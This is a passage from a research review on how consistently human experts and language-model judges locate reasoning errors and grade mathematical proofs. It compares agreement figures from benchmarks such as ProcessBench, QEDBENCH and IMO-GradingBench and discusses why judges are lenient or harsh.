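The nine mathematicians also drew different conclusions about what the student knew. In a proof about numbers n for which n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, one mathematician didn't mind a jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", because she thought nobody would write the rest of the proof without understanding that step. Another said she would accept a shortened proof from a student in an advanced analysis course, but would find it less convincing from a student in an introductory one. One strict mathematician wanted a polished proof in complete sentences and would deduct heavily for a bare series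 of equations, while a more lenient one was happy with "serious gaps" if the student was heading in the right direction.

A grader's own standard could also change. One of the nine said she marked generously in the first couple of weeks of a course and more strictly from the middle of the semester. Three said they would forgive gaps in an exam that they wouldn't forgive in homework. Such a grader could give the same text two different marks without changing her mind about the mathematics.

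An earlier paper, *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018), used data from the same interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It focused on how much the evaluations varied. According to Davies and colleagues, mathematicians often gave full marks to a proof by an instructor but gave the same proof a different score when a student had supposedly written it.

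The design makes the effect of the author hard to measure. Everyone saw the colleague's version first, and the interviewer then asked directly whether the change of author made a difference, which may have encouraged them to say yes. Weber and colleagues describe a cleaner experiment, in which Inglis and Mejia-Ramos randomly split 190 mathematicians into two groups and asked them to rate how persuasive an argument was from 0 to 100. One group was told that the argument came from a book by J. E. Littlewood, a famous mathematician, and rated it more than 17 points higher than the group that saw it without a name. However, the argument wasn't a proof, and the effect disappeared when the same study used deductive proofs, possibly because those proofs were simple.

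In interviews and surveys, though, mathematicians say that the author matters. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. One said that when he saw something strange in a student's proof, he would "usually just assume its nonsense", but he would look deeper if a mathematician had written it. Among the 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% said it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a submitted proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed.

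### Which disagreements carry over to model output?

Most of the disagreement in these studies has four causes. Some mathematicians miss errors that others catch, and they also differ over which gaps are acceptable, judge the seriousness of an error differently, and guess differently about what the author understood. These causes need different remedies, and some matter more than others when the author is a language model.

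The problem of missed errors applies fully to step labelling, and it gets worse as solutions get longer. A labeller who misjudges one step in 100, independently each time, would label a 50-step solution without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Careful reading by experts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Weber and colleagues cite an estimate from 1972 that half of all published proofs contain errors. Missed errors are easy to recognise once found, so a labeller who overlooked a wrong sign will normally change the label when a colleague points it out. The 24 mathematicians who stood by the calculus argument had heard the objection and still disagreed with it, so their disagreement needs a different remedy.

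That case comes from different standards for gaps, which probably carry over most strongly to step labelling. A university grader can ask what the course has covered, but a model's solution may come with no course or stated reader, so labellers have to imagine one unless the instructions supply it. They could split over line 4 of the divisibility proof as the eight mathematicians did. Under the rule that Yeadon and colleagues use, the unjustified swap would clearly pass because it is plausible and not false, but it would clearly fail under a rule that requires a reason for every non-obvious swap.

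Adding more labellers doesn't solve this. Suppose a project takes the majority verdict of three mathematicians on the calculus argument. If each pure mathematician has a 17% chance of accepting it, a panel of three would accept it about 8% of the time. A panel of three applied mathematicians would accept it half the time. The pure panels would agree closely with one another, but the project couldn't use that agreement to decide which standard to apply.

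Different views of severity matter less when a step is simply labelled right or wrong, because the labeller doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for an error. A miscopied number and a false theorem both make a step wrong. This reduces disagreement but loses information about severity that a developer might want. Some disagreement remains, since labellers still have to decide whether a misnamed variable is an error at all.

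Differences in severity return in full when experts mark model-written proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues collected expert marks from 0 to 7 for 435 such proofs. They call partial credit "highly subjective and inconsistent across solutions" without a clear marking scheme, so they gave their graders one for each problem. This fits Moore's finding that shared criteria weren't enough to produce similar marks for student proofs.

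Guesses about the author's understanding should mostly not affect step labels. They make sense in teaching, where a mark is partly a judgement of the student and partly a message to them, but a step label has neither purpose. Labelers also have no exam time limit to make allowances for, and no reason to get stricter as the semester goes on.

The habit of making such guesses may be harder to drop. It seemed reasonable to assume that a student wouldn't write the rest of the proof without understanding why n is even. This inference is much weaker for a language model, which has learned from many correct proofs and can produce the usual wording around a step it hasn't justified. If a labeller supplies the missing justification, the label reflects the labeller's reasoning instead of the model's.

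Trust in the source could have a similar effect. A labeller who knows that a solution comes from a leading model might expect it to be right, as the mathematicians did with a colleague's lecture, and might treat the same text from a weak model as a student's work. The Littlewood experiment gives some reason to take this seriously for informal arguments, though not for simple proofs. University graders usually know whose work they are marking, but a labelling project can easily avoid the problem by not telling labellers which model wrote the solution.

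## How consistently do people find the first wrong step in a model's solution?

Experts usually agree on whether a hard solution contains an error but often disagree about where it is. The fullest evidence comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who collected physics solutions and compared people with one another in a small pilot and with language models in the main study.

### Six annotators and 18 solutions

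The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects. Yeadon and colleagues set aside nine of them for the pilot. The lead author labelled the solutions to three questions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then worked independently on the 18 solutions to the other six questions. Pairs of annotators gave the same judgement this often:

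| Judgement | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step has the first error? | 43.4% |
| The same, allowing a one-step difference | 64.3% |

Six annotators make 15 pairs, so each figure averages up to 270 comparisons. But the comparisons all come from six questions, and a different six could have given noticeably different results.

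Allowing a one-step difference seems reasonable, because Yeadon and colleagues found that either of two neighbouring steps could often be defended as the first error. But allowing this difference also makes chance matches more common, which explains part of the rise from 43% to 64%. Two people who picked steps at random from a ten-step solution would name the same step 10% of the time and be within one step of each other 28% of the time.

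Annotators can also choose steps that are much further apart. The study's instructions describe a problem in which a body falls from height R. The solution gives the height as 2R at step 2 and uses 2R consistently after that. At step 7 it makes a separate mistake that determines the final answer. The first error is at step 2, but an annotator who asks why the answer is wrong will name step 7.

Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement, since readers can differ over whether a line in an abandoned attempt was a claim or only a trial. In one solution from the main study, the model stated that a quantity was 1, calculated several steps later that it was d, and continued with the correct value. Yeadon and colleagues' rule still counts the early statement as the first error, but someone judging the argument as a whole might find no error. Of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty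 step, eight had an error that the model either repaired or made in an exploratory branch, so whether a third of this group counts as faulty depends on that rule.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information for annotators to decide. In *ARBOR* (2026), which presents a method for locating failures in long chains of thought, annotators reviewed places where a model appeared to abandon a line of reasoning. In about one case in eight, they couldn't make the required judgement about the abandoned branch from the text alone.

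The pilot annotators also rated each solution's coherence and classified each error by type. They gave the same coherence rating 92% of the time, so that rating carried almost no information. Two of the error types accounted for about three-quarters of the choices. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions from the main study.

### Physicists and models label the same solutions

In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, nearly all of them only once. Before the researchers excluded some questions, the physicists had returned 204 annotations for 198 solutions, so at most six solutions had more than one. The pilot is therefore the study's only real measure of agreement between people.

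Two language models labelled all 237 solutions separately from the physicists. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each solution on its own, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything.

The physicists and the models agreed on the final answer for 95.6% of the solutions that both labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time. Picking steps at random would have produced 15.1% agreement, so the agreement corrected for chance, calculated as for kappa, is (0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151), or about 0.43.

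Agreement falls in the same order as in the pilot, so the pilot result is less likely to have been a fluke, but we can't tell from it whether the physicists or the models were right when they disagreed. The lead author settled those disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and consulted two newer models in the process. These decisions set the label for 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 with a right answer and a faulty step, so two-thirds of the labels in that group rest largely on one person's judgement.

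### Easy tasks, near-perfect agreement

Other studies report far higher agreement. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues had at least three people look for the first mistake in each of 1,200 model-written solutions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and works for any number of raters. Alpha was between 0.979 and 0.998, although the annotators had no expertise in the tasks.

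Tyen and colleagues chose simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap, partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. In one solution, the model has to sort four words but lists only three at the fourth step, so anyone who counts the words will mark that step.

The number of steps can't explain the difference from the physics pilot, because the word-sorting solutions averaged 11.7 steps and the faulty physics solutions in the main study typically had 10 to 13. Planted errors can't explain it either, because the errors in Tyen and colleagues' study came from the model itself. The two tasks do differ in how much an annotator has to know and work out before calling a step false.

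ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of difficulty within a single project. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. The researchers hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. These experts still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers, unlike Lightman and colleagues, gave them reference solutions. This probably raises agreement, because every annotator then has the same method in mind.

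Three experts labelled each solution, and each either named the earliest wrong step or said there was none. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth expert until three gave the same label. The next table gives the share of solutions in the finished benchmark on which the first three experts were unanimous:

| Source of problems | Faulty solutions | Error-free solutions |
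|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 67% | 96% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59% | 92% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 85% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 48% | 80% |

Agreement falls from the top of the table to the bottom, and it is always lower for faulty solutions than for correct ones. This gap arises partly because annotators who see an error must also choose the same step, and every step is a possible choice. The instructions also left room for disagreement by counting a missing necessary justification as an error and encouraging experts to rely on their own judgement. That can lead to splits like the one among mathematicians over the unjustified swap in the calculus argument.

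Difficulty seems to affect agreement more than length does, though longer solutions give annotators more places to disagree. Agreement was lower on the faulty Omni-MATH solutions than on those from OlympiadBench, even though the Omni-MATH solutions were slightly shorter on average (8.6 steps against 8.9). Of the nine subject areas in *LSR-Ben*, deductive logic had the longest solutions, averaging 21 steps, and its annotators ended up unanimous on 76% of them. In the area with the shortest solutions, which averaged eight steps, annotators were unanimous on only 72%.

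### Different ways of measuring agreement

The size of the steps affects agreement, regardless of how carefully annotators read. If the ten lines of a solution were merged into five paragraphs, two annotators who had chosen neighbouring lines would often agree, because both lines would be in the same paragraph. The single-operation steps in the physics solutions therefore make exact agreement harder. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redivide every solution into logically complete steps.

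Agreement on individual steps also looks higher than agreement on the first error. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people marked errors in the steps of puzzle solutions, and pairs of them agreed 89% to 93% of the time. These are raw percentages, and the instructions told annotators to mark an error when in doubt, which settles many borderline cases. Two annotators name the same first error only if they agree on every step up to that point. If they have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each step, they will agree on all of the first eight steps 43% of the time.

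Some benchmarks use planted errors, so checkers only have to confirm an error at a known location. For PRMBench, researchers had a language model insert errors into correct solutions, and people then checked the results. Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models actually make, and they used only natural errors in *Hard2Verify*. None of the studies here compares agreement on planted and natural errors in otherwise similar solutions, so the size of the effect on agreement is unknown. It seems likely to be large, because a planted error normally makes one step clearly false, while a natural error may develop gradually over several vague lines.

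Agreement also depends on whether researchers measure it before or after annotators discuss their labels. In *LSR-Ben*, three annotators first worked separately. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could change their own label or argue back, and a second round followed. The reported 76.4% unanimity was measured after this process. (The figures for the nine subject areas average about 81%, which doesn't quite fit that total.) Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also pressure an annotator who was right into changing their label, and the final figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

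*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much discussion can improve agreement between annotators. Two annotators classifying explanations of model failures agreed on 71.4% of one set of cases before they discussed the categories. Afterwards, agreement was 88.2% overall. The first figure covers only 21 cases, though, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 86%.

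### What happens to the disputed solutions?

Researchers often discard a solution if its annotators can't agree. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because no three out of five experts gave the same label. *LSR-Ben* discarded about 15%, including some solutions that had a wrong answer but in which annotators had found no error.

The same thing happens with AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, TRAJERRBENCH, from records of failed tasks. Annotators looked for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, which is not necessarily the first false step. Three people labelled each of 110 coding attempts, which averaged about 120 steps. On 24 of them, no two people chose the same step, and the researchers kept the other 86.

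They calculated agreement on those 86, and pairs of annotators matched on 66.7%. In the 24 discarded attempts, pairs had by definition never matched. Putting these back lowers the figure to 0.667 × 86 / 110, or about 52%. The same correction works for the other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Measure | Disputed items removed | Disputed items put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | First three experts unanimous | 66% | 46% |
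| *LSR-Ben* | All three unanimous after discussion | 76% | 65% or slightly more |
| TRAJERRBENCH, coding | Pairs agree | 67% | 52% |

The ProcessBench result is closer to the physics pilot's than it first appears. The first three experts were unanimous 46% of the time. When they weren't, at most one of the three pairs could agree, so on average two experts gave the same label at most 64% of the time. That figure includes the solutions they agreed were error-free.

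Discarding disputed solutions is reasonable because a benchmark needs a label to score against, and a label that five experts can't agree on would mostly add noise. But the remaining errors are clearer than those a judge will be used to find in practice. Zheng and colleagues found that hard problems and wrong answers needed the most annotators, so the discarded solutions probably come disproportionately from those groups. A judge's score on the rest then overestimates how well the judge would do on unfiltered solutions.

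Selection can happen before labeling begins. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) report a kappa of 0.78 between two people who looked for the earliest decisive mistake in failed coding attempts. They measured agreement before any discussion, which makes the figure more informative than most. But they had kept only 102 of 500 attempts. They removed attempts with unclear tasks or unfair tests, and also every attempt that failed more than one test, because several failures can have several causes. To keep exploration from being labeled as error, their guidelines told annotators to mark an error only when the agent had committed to a wrong direction.

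Wang and colleagues also tested 30 of their labels by replacing the marked step with a corrected one and letting the agent continue, which most studies can't do. All 30 attempts then succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but it doesn't prove that they were the earliest decisive mistakes, since correcting a later one would also have led to success.

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, has the most extreme selection of solutions. Two people agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time across 200 solutions, but the researchers had drawn these from the ones on which two language models had already given identical labels for every step.

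Qi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for the step responsible for the failure in 400 failed customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps. This seems to contradict the results above, but these tasks were shorter and needed less expertise than the coding ones. The annotators also knew which requirements the agent had failed to meet and had seen the steps that three language models proposed. Choosing among three suggestions is much easier than searching through 29 steps. Each model's suggestions matched the final labels between 53% and 77% of the time, so the annotators weren't simply copying one model, but the suggestions may still have drawn them towards the same few steps.

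When three people marked every error in 50 other failed attempts, their agreement (kappa) was 0.54. It fell to 0.38 when they judged whether each error was later repaired, persisted or had no effect. This supports Yeadon and colleagues' decision not to ask their annotators which error did the most damage.

### Two models with the same rubric

Disagreement about reasoning isn't limited to people. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a PRM for systems that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A model called QwQ-32B supplied the step labels, with the correct answer in front of it. To check them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 label 500 samples again under the same rubric. Kappa was 0.61 overall, but it varied greatly with the kind of step:

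| Kind of step | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.82 |
| Search query | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 0.12 |

A kappa of 0.12 means agreement was barely better than chance. Under the rubric, a reasoning step is good if it extracts useful information or identifies something the system still needs to find out, and bad if it only restates what came before. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of that judgement. They still consider QwQ-32B a trustworthy labeller because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit and 0.5% of the training data. This argument is fair for their system, which mostly searches and answers, but it would be a poor one for using the same method on mathematical solutions, where nearly every step is reasoning.

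Their own team also labelled 50 solutions by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. This raw percentage combines all kinds of steps, so it could hide the same weakness.

Low agreement can also come from the instructions. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a model inspect solutions to school-level problems in 11 languages and look for one kind of failure, in which the solver notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers agreed with the model almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.93) but hardly at all on whether this failure had occurred (0.09). Two native speakers agreed with each other fairly well (0.66). When Beesetty gave the same model the exact instructions the people had used, its agreement with a second group of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so most of the gap had come from the wording of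 the instructions.

These figures exclude 21 cases that the second group called unclear, so even here agreement was measured only on the clearer cases. By tracing the disputed cases, Beesetty discovered that the Bengali and Chinese translations of some problems had lost an essential clause, so the reference answer no longer fitted the question. The study might have missed this fault if it had discarded every disputed case.

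In *PRO-Step*, both models had the same rubric, so a difference in wording can't explain the 0.12. More likely, judges interpret "useful information" differently.

### How high could a perfect judge score?

If a benchmark's label is wrong, a judge that finds the real error loses the point.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose every faulty solution has one true first error, each annotator finds it with probability p, and two annotators who miss it rarely pick the same wrong step. Then:

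agreement between two annotators ≈ p²

With the pilot's agreement of 0.434, p is about 0.66. A perfect judge would score only about 66% against the labels of one such annotator, and a judge as good as the annotators would score about 43%. Measured differences between judges also shrink. If one judge finds 90% of the errors and another finds 60%, they would score about 59% and 40%.

Majority votes and adjudication should produce better labels than a single annotator, so the limit for a finished benchmark is higher, though it is hard to say by how much. The model also depends on there always being one true answer. If two neighbouring steps are equally defensible, an exact-match score penalises a judge for a choice that isn't a mistake.

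A judge model's low score can still be mostly due to its own mistakes. GPT-4, the best model that Tyen and colleagues tested in 2023, matched their labels only 53% of the time. The human annotators had agreed almost perfectly, so doubtful labels can't account for much of the other 47%. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models do substantially better on the same benchmark, which confirms that there was room to improve.

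The coding part of TRAJERRBENCH is similar. Its pairwise agreement of 66.7% means that all three annotators agreed on half of the 86 attempts and two of the three agreed on the other half. An average annotator therefore matched the final label 83% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward that label. The best automatic system matched it 24% of the time, which is far too low to be explained by unreliable labels.

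Doubtful labels appear to explain only some of the model judges' misses on the physics solutions. Without the reference answer, the judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested named the labelled step in 26% of faulty solutions on average. This rose to only 38% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the labelling models and the final label all agreed. With the reference answer, the judges named the labelled step in 38% of all faulty solutions and 63% of those 19. Yeadon and colleagues warn that these 19 errors are probably also easier to find, so the increases overstate the effect of doubtful labels.

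## How closely do models match experts when they grade proofs?

The better model judges agree with experts about 82% to 87% of the time on whether a proof passes. They match the exact grade much less often, and many are consistently too generous or too strict. A grade for a whole proof is coarser than a step label, but a judge that gets the grade wrong has usually missed a bad step, flagged a good one, or given a real error the wrong weight.

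### Seven judges and 48 experts

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared how models and experts grade proofs in university mathematics. They took 272 problems in ten fields from sources such as graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, and reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models wrote the proofs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and o3-deep-research. The 48 experts, all with at least some PhD-level coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs.

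The experts gave each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with one small oversight, such as a fact left unexplained, gets 0.9, and a proof with a small error gets 0.75. Gonzalez and colleagues count 0.9 or more as a pass. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. The main text doesn't give the rate at which the first two agreed, so we can't tell how much of the gap between model judges and experts would also appear between two experts.

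The seven judges were GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick. For each problem, they received a rubric that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and the experts had revised. Drafting the rubrics may have given GPT-5.2 Pro a small advantage as a judge.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges, and the kappas and the two figures marked "about" follow from the published rates:

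| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 0.56 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because many of its mistakes cancelled out. It disagreed with the experts on about 21% of the proofs, compared with about 18% for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose pass rate was further from theirs.

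"Flawed" here includes proofs that the experts gave 0.75. A judge that treats a small error as an oversight will give such a proof 0.9 and pass it, so the 38.0% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 Pro missed 38% of the errors.

The abstract mentions a mean score inflation of up to 0.36. That maximum comes from combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher on average than the experts did. Over all ten fields, its average was 0.901 and the experts' was 0.795, a difference of 0.106. GPT-5.2 Pro's average was only 0.035 higher than the experts'. The combinatorics figure seems to be based on just 11 problems, since the solvers' pass rates in that field are multiples of one eleventh.

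In complex analysis, some judges were too strict instead. Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 below the experts, and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 below. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because the experts accepted proofs that left out routine steps, while the judges penalized the omissions. This category is also small, but the explanation fits the fact that mathematicians often disagreed with each other over which gaps a proof may contain.

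### Why can average grades match when single grades don't?

Some published results look much better than these. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a grading prompt, a reference solution and guidelines for each problem. It graded 840 proofs by 14 models on 60 olympiad-style problems. The models' average grades from ProofAutoGrader had a linear correlation with their average grades from human experts of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

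Each of these correlations compares 14 pairs of averages, and averages can agree when the individual grades don't. Suppose a model writes 30 proofs, of which 10 deserve 7 points and 20 deserve 0, and a judge grades them like this:

| | Judge: 7 | Judge: 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Expert: 0 | 3 | 17 |

The expert and the judge both give an average grade of 2.33, but the judge's grade is wrong by the full seven points on six of the 30 proofs. The correlation between their grades would also stay the same if the judge added a point to every grade.

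The wide spread in the 14 models' scores also helps explain the high correlation. On the advanced problems, experts gave the weakest model 2.9% of the available points and the strongest 65.7%, and even an imprecise grader can rank models that far apart correctly. When Luong and colleagues repeated the comparison on 170 of their internal systems, the correlation fell to 0.87.

Their confusion matrix, a table like the one above but with four grades, shows that ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" (0 points) with "partial" (1 point). This kind of mistake barely changes the average. If the judge gave 1 instead of 0 to ten of 30 proofs, the average would rise by only a third of a point, even though a third of the grades would be wrong.

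IMO-GradingBench, from the same paper, tests how well models grade individual proofs. It contains 1,000 proofs with expert grades, split about equally between "correct", "almost", "partial" and "incorrect". The best of five judges, o3, matched the experts' category for 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, matched it for 44.3%. Guessing would match about 25%.

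Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the contrast with ProofAutoGrader. One is the averaging, and the other is that the judges in this test saw only the problem and the proof, with no reference solution or guidelines. Because both conditions changed at once, the results don't show how much each contributed.

### Newer judges with a reference solution

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave newer judges the reference solutions and tested them on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. A proof passed if it got 6 or 7 points.

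| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 |

The first four judges are too close to rank. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, and GPT-OSS-120B's result was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B, 87.3% to 84.2%.

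GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much to run as Claude Opus 4.7. Thinking for longer helped some judges and not others. GPT-OSS-120B went from 72% agreement at its lowest setting to 84% at its highest, on a different sample, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% whether it used about 2,400 tokens of reasoning per proof or 10,400. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

These kappas are higher than those from university mathematics, but the proofs, pass marks and judges all differ, so the increase doesn't reliably measure progress. Experts still seem to be ahead of models on exact grades. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, the two experts who graded the USA Mathematical Olympiad solutions agreed with each other (QWK 0.76) more closely than any of 20 models agreed with the experts' grades.

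Grayzel also examined the disagreements, using a panel of the three cheaper judges that passed a proof only if all three passed it. The panel differed from the human grade on 121 of the 1,000 proofs, and in 45 of those cases it passed a proof that the expert had failed. But 32 of those 45 proofs had a human grade of 4 or 5, and the prompt allowed the judges to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. The closest scores available for these proofs were 1 and 6, and 6 is a pass. Much of the panel's apparent leniency could therefore come from the scale.

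GPT-5.5 then graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the expert on 22 and with the panel on 18. Its explanations typically depended on one technical judgment, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Eight mathematicians could not settle the same question when they judged the divisibility proof. A stronger judge can't settle it either unless the instructions specify which theorems a solution may use.

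### Are models stricter with students?

On students' work, model judges have often been too strict. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a model each graded every answer by choosing items from a rubric. The model was o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, with two copies proposing grades and a third choosing between them.

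| Graders compared | Quality of the solution | Quality of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistant | 86.67% | 95.33% |
| Graduate assistant and model | 67.33% | 82.00% |
| Undergraduate assistant and model | 62.67% | 78.67% |

These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Much of the gap comes from the last part of the question, where the two assistants agreed on 93% of the solutions but the model agreed with each of them on only 33%. Over the other four parts, the assistants agreed with each other 85% of the time and the model agreed with the graduate assistant 76% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 19 points to 9.

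When two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The model often found the mistakes but penalized them more harshly than the assistants did, perhaps because the rubric let the grader decide whether an error was "major" or "minor". It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to omit. This seems similar to the disagreement about gaps in complex analysis, except that here the model lacked information about what a particular class had been taught.

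Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tried to correct this harshness by changing the prompt. They had human grades for 28 seven-question discrete mathematics exams, and they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, two versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They started with a strict prompt that required explicit evidence and complete justification. When early results looked too harsh, they added a liberal prompt that allowed credit for valid ideas despite poor notation or presentation.

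The liberal prompt brought all six models closer to the human scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most in relative terms, with its average error on a student's total falling from 12.7 points to 8.0. That is still a large error, because the students' totals spanned only about 30 points. No model matched the human score exactly on more than 22% of the answers.

But the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. A more generous prompt can raise everyone's score towards the right level without making the model better at telling strong answers from weak ones. With only 28 exams, both correlations are very uncertain (the 95% intervals run from about 0.26 to 0.78 and from −0.04 to 0.63), so it isn't clear that the ranking got worse, though there is little sign that it got better.

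The most favourable result for models comes from a computer vision exam in which two people graded each of 570 students. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, report that their best setup had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders differed by 2.61. That setup was the best of 171, which biases the comparison in its favour, and a practical computer science exam is only weak evidence about grading proofs. Still, the result suggests that models can match human graders when the prompt and the marking suit them.

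### Missed errors, invented errors and different weights

A model's grade for a proof can differ from an expert's because the model missed an error, flagged one that doesn't exist, or penalized a real one more or less heavily. The grade rarely shows which, but the distinction matters a great deal for step labels.

ProofAutoGrader missed an error in a proof that the expert scored 0 out of 7. The proof went from a ≥ b and a ≥ c to b ≥ c, which doesn't follow, since 10 is at least 1 and at least 5, but 1 is not at least 5. ProofAutoGrader accepted the step as a correct substitution.

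The judges in *QEDBENCH* missed a larger error when an abstract algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some solvers "proved" it by inventing algebraic properties. Experts gave such proofs 0, but nearly every judge gave them 0.9. A judge that misses errors like these would label a wrong step as right.

**Invented errors** are harder to document, because a low score for a sound proof has several possible explanations. When DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the sound proofs, it may have marked correct steps as wrong, or it may have treated a forgivable oversight as an error. In the clearest cases, a judge deducted points for something that wasn't a mathematical fault. One problem asked for a proof that two statements were equivalent, but one direction was false, and a solver gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 described the counterexample as accurate but gave the solution 0.75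 because the problem had asked for a proof. In the teaching-assistant study, o3-mini sometimes lowered a grade because the student's method differed from the instructor's.

An expert and a model can weigh the same error differently. One geometry proof relied on a lemma that was false as written because it left out a condition. The expert gave the proof 6 out of 7 because the fix was easy and the rest was complete. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 on the grounds that the whole argument depended on a false lemma. If both had been labelling steps instead, both could have marked the lemma wrong.

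The harsh grades from o3-mini may overstate its disagreement with the teaching assistants in the same way.

### Why some judges are lenient and others harsh

The prompt is one cause of harsh grading. Habibullah and colleagues traced the harshest grading in their study to two sentences that told the model to withhold credit. One of them, "never give partial credit", was enough alone to make two of the three models stop grading. Neither a stern tone nor the size of the model had this effect.

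Gonzalez and colleagues found that instructions made less difference. They had the models grade the proofs again with a rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without derivation. Llama 4 Maverick still passed 72.1% of the flawed proofs, down from 74.8%, while DeepSeek-V3 failed 16.1% of the sound ones, up from 12.3%. The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity" and point out that GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. That small change is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts had graded only with the original rubric. A judge that followed the new rubric perfectly could have agreed with them less.

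Some models also consistently grade too high or too low. Under Grayzel's prompt, Gemma-4-31B graded about half a point too high on the seven-point scale and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 0.8 points too low, and these tendencies persisted when he ran the judges again. The models' ranking also changed between datasets. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest kappa of the three cheaper judges on IMO-GradingBench and the highest on the 435 proofs that Ma and colleagues collected.

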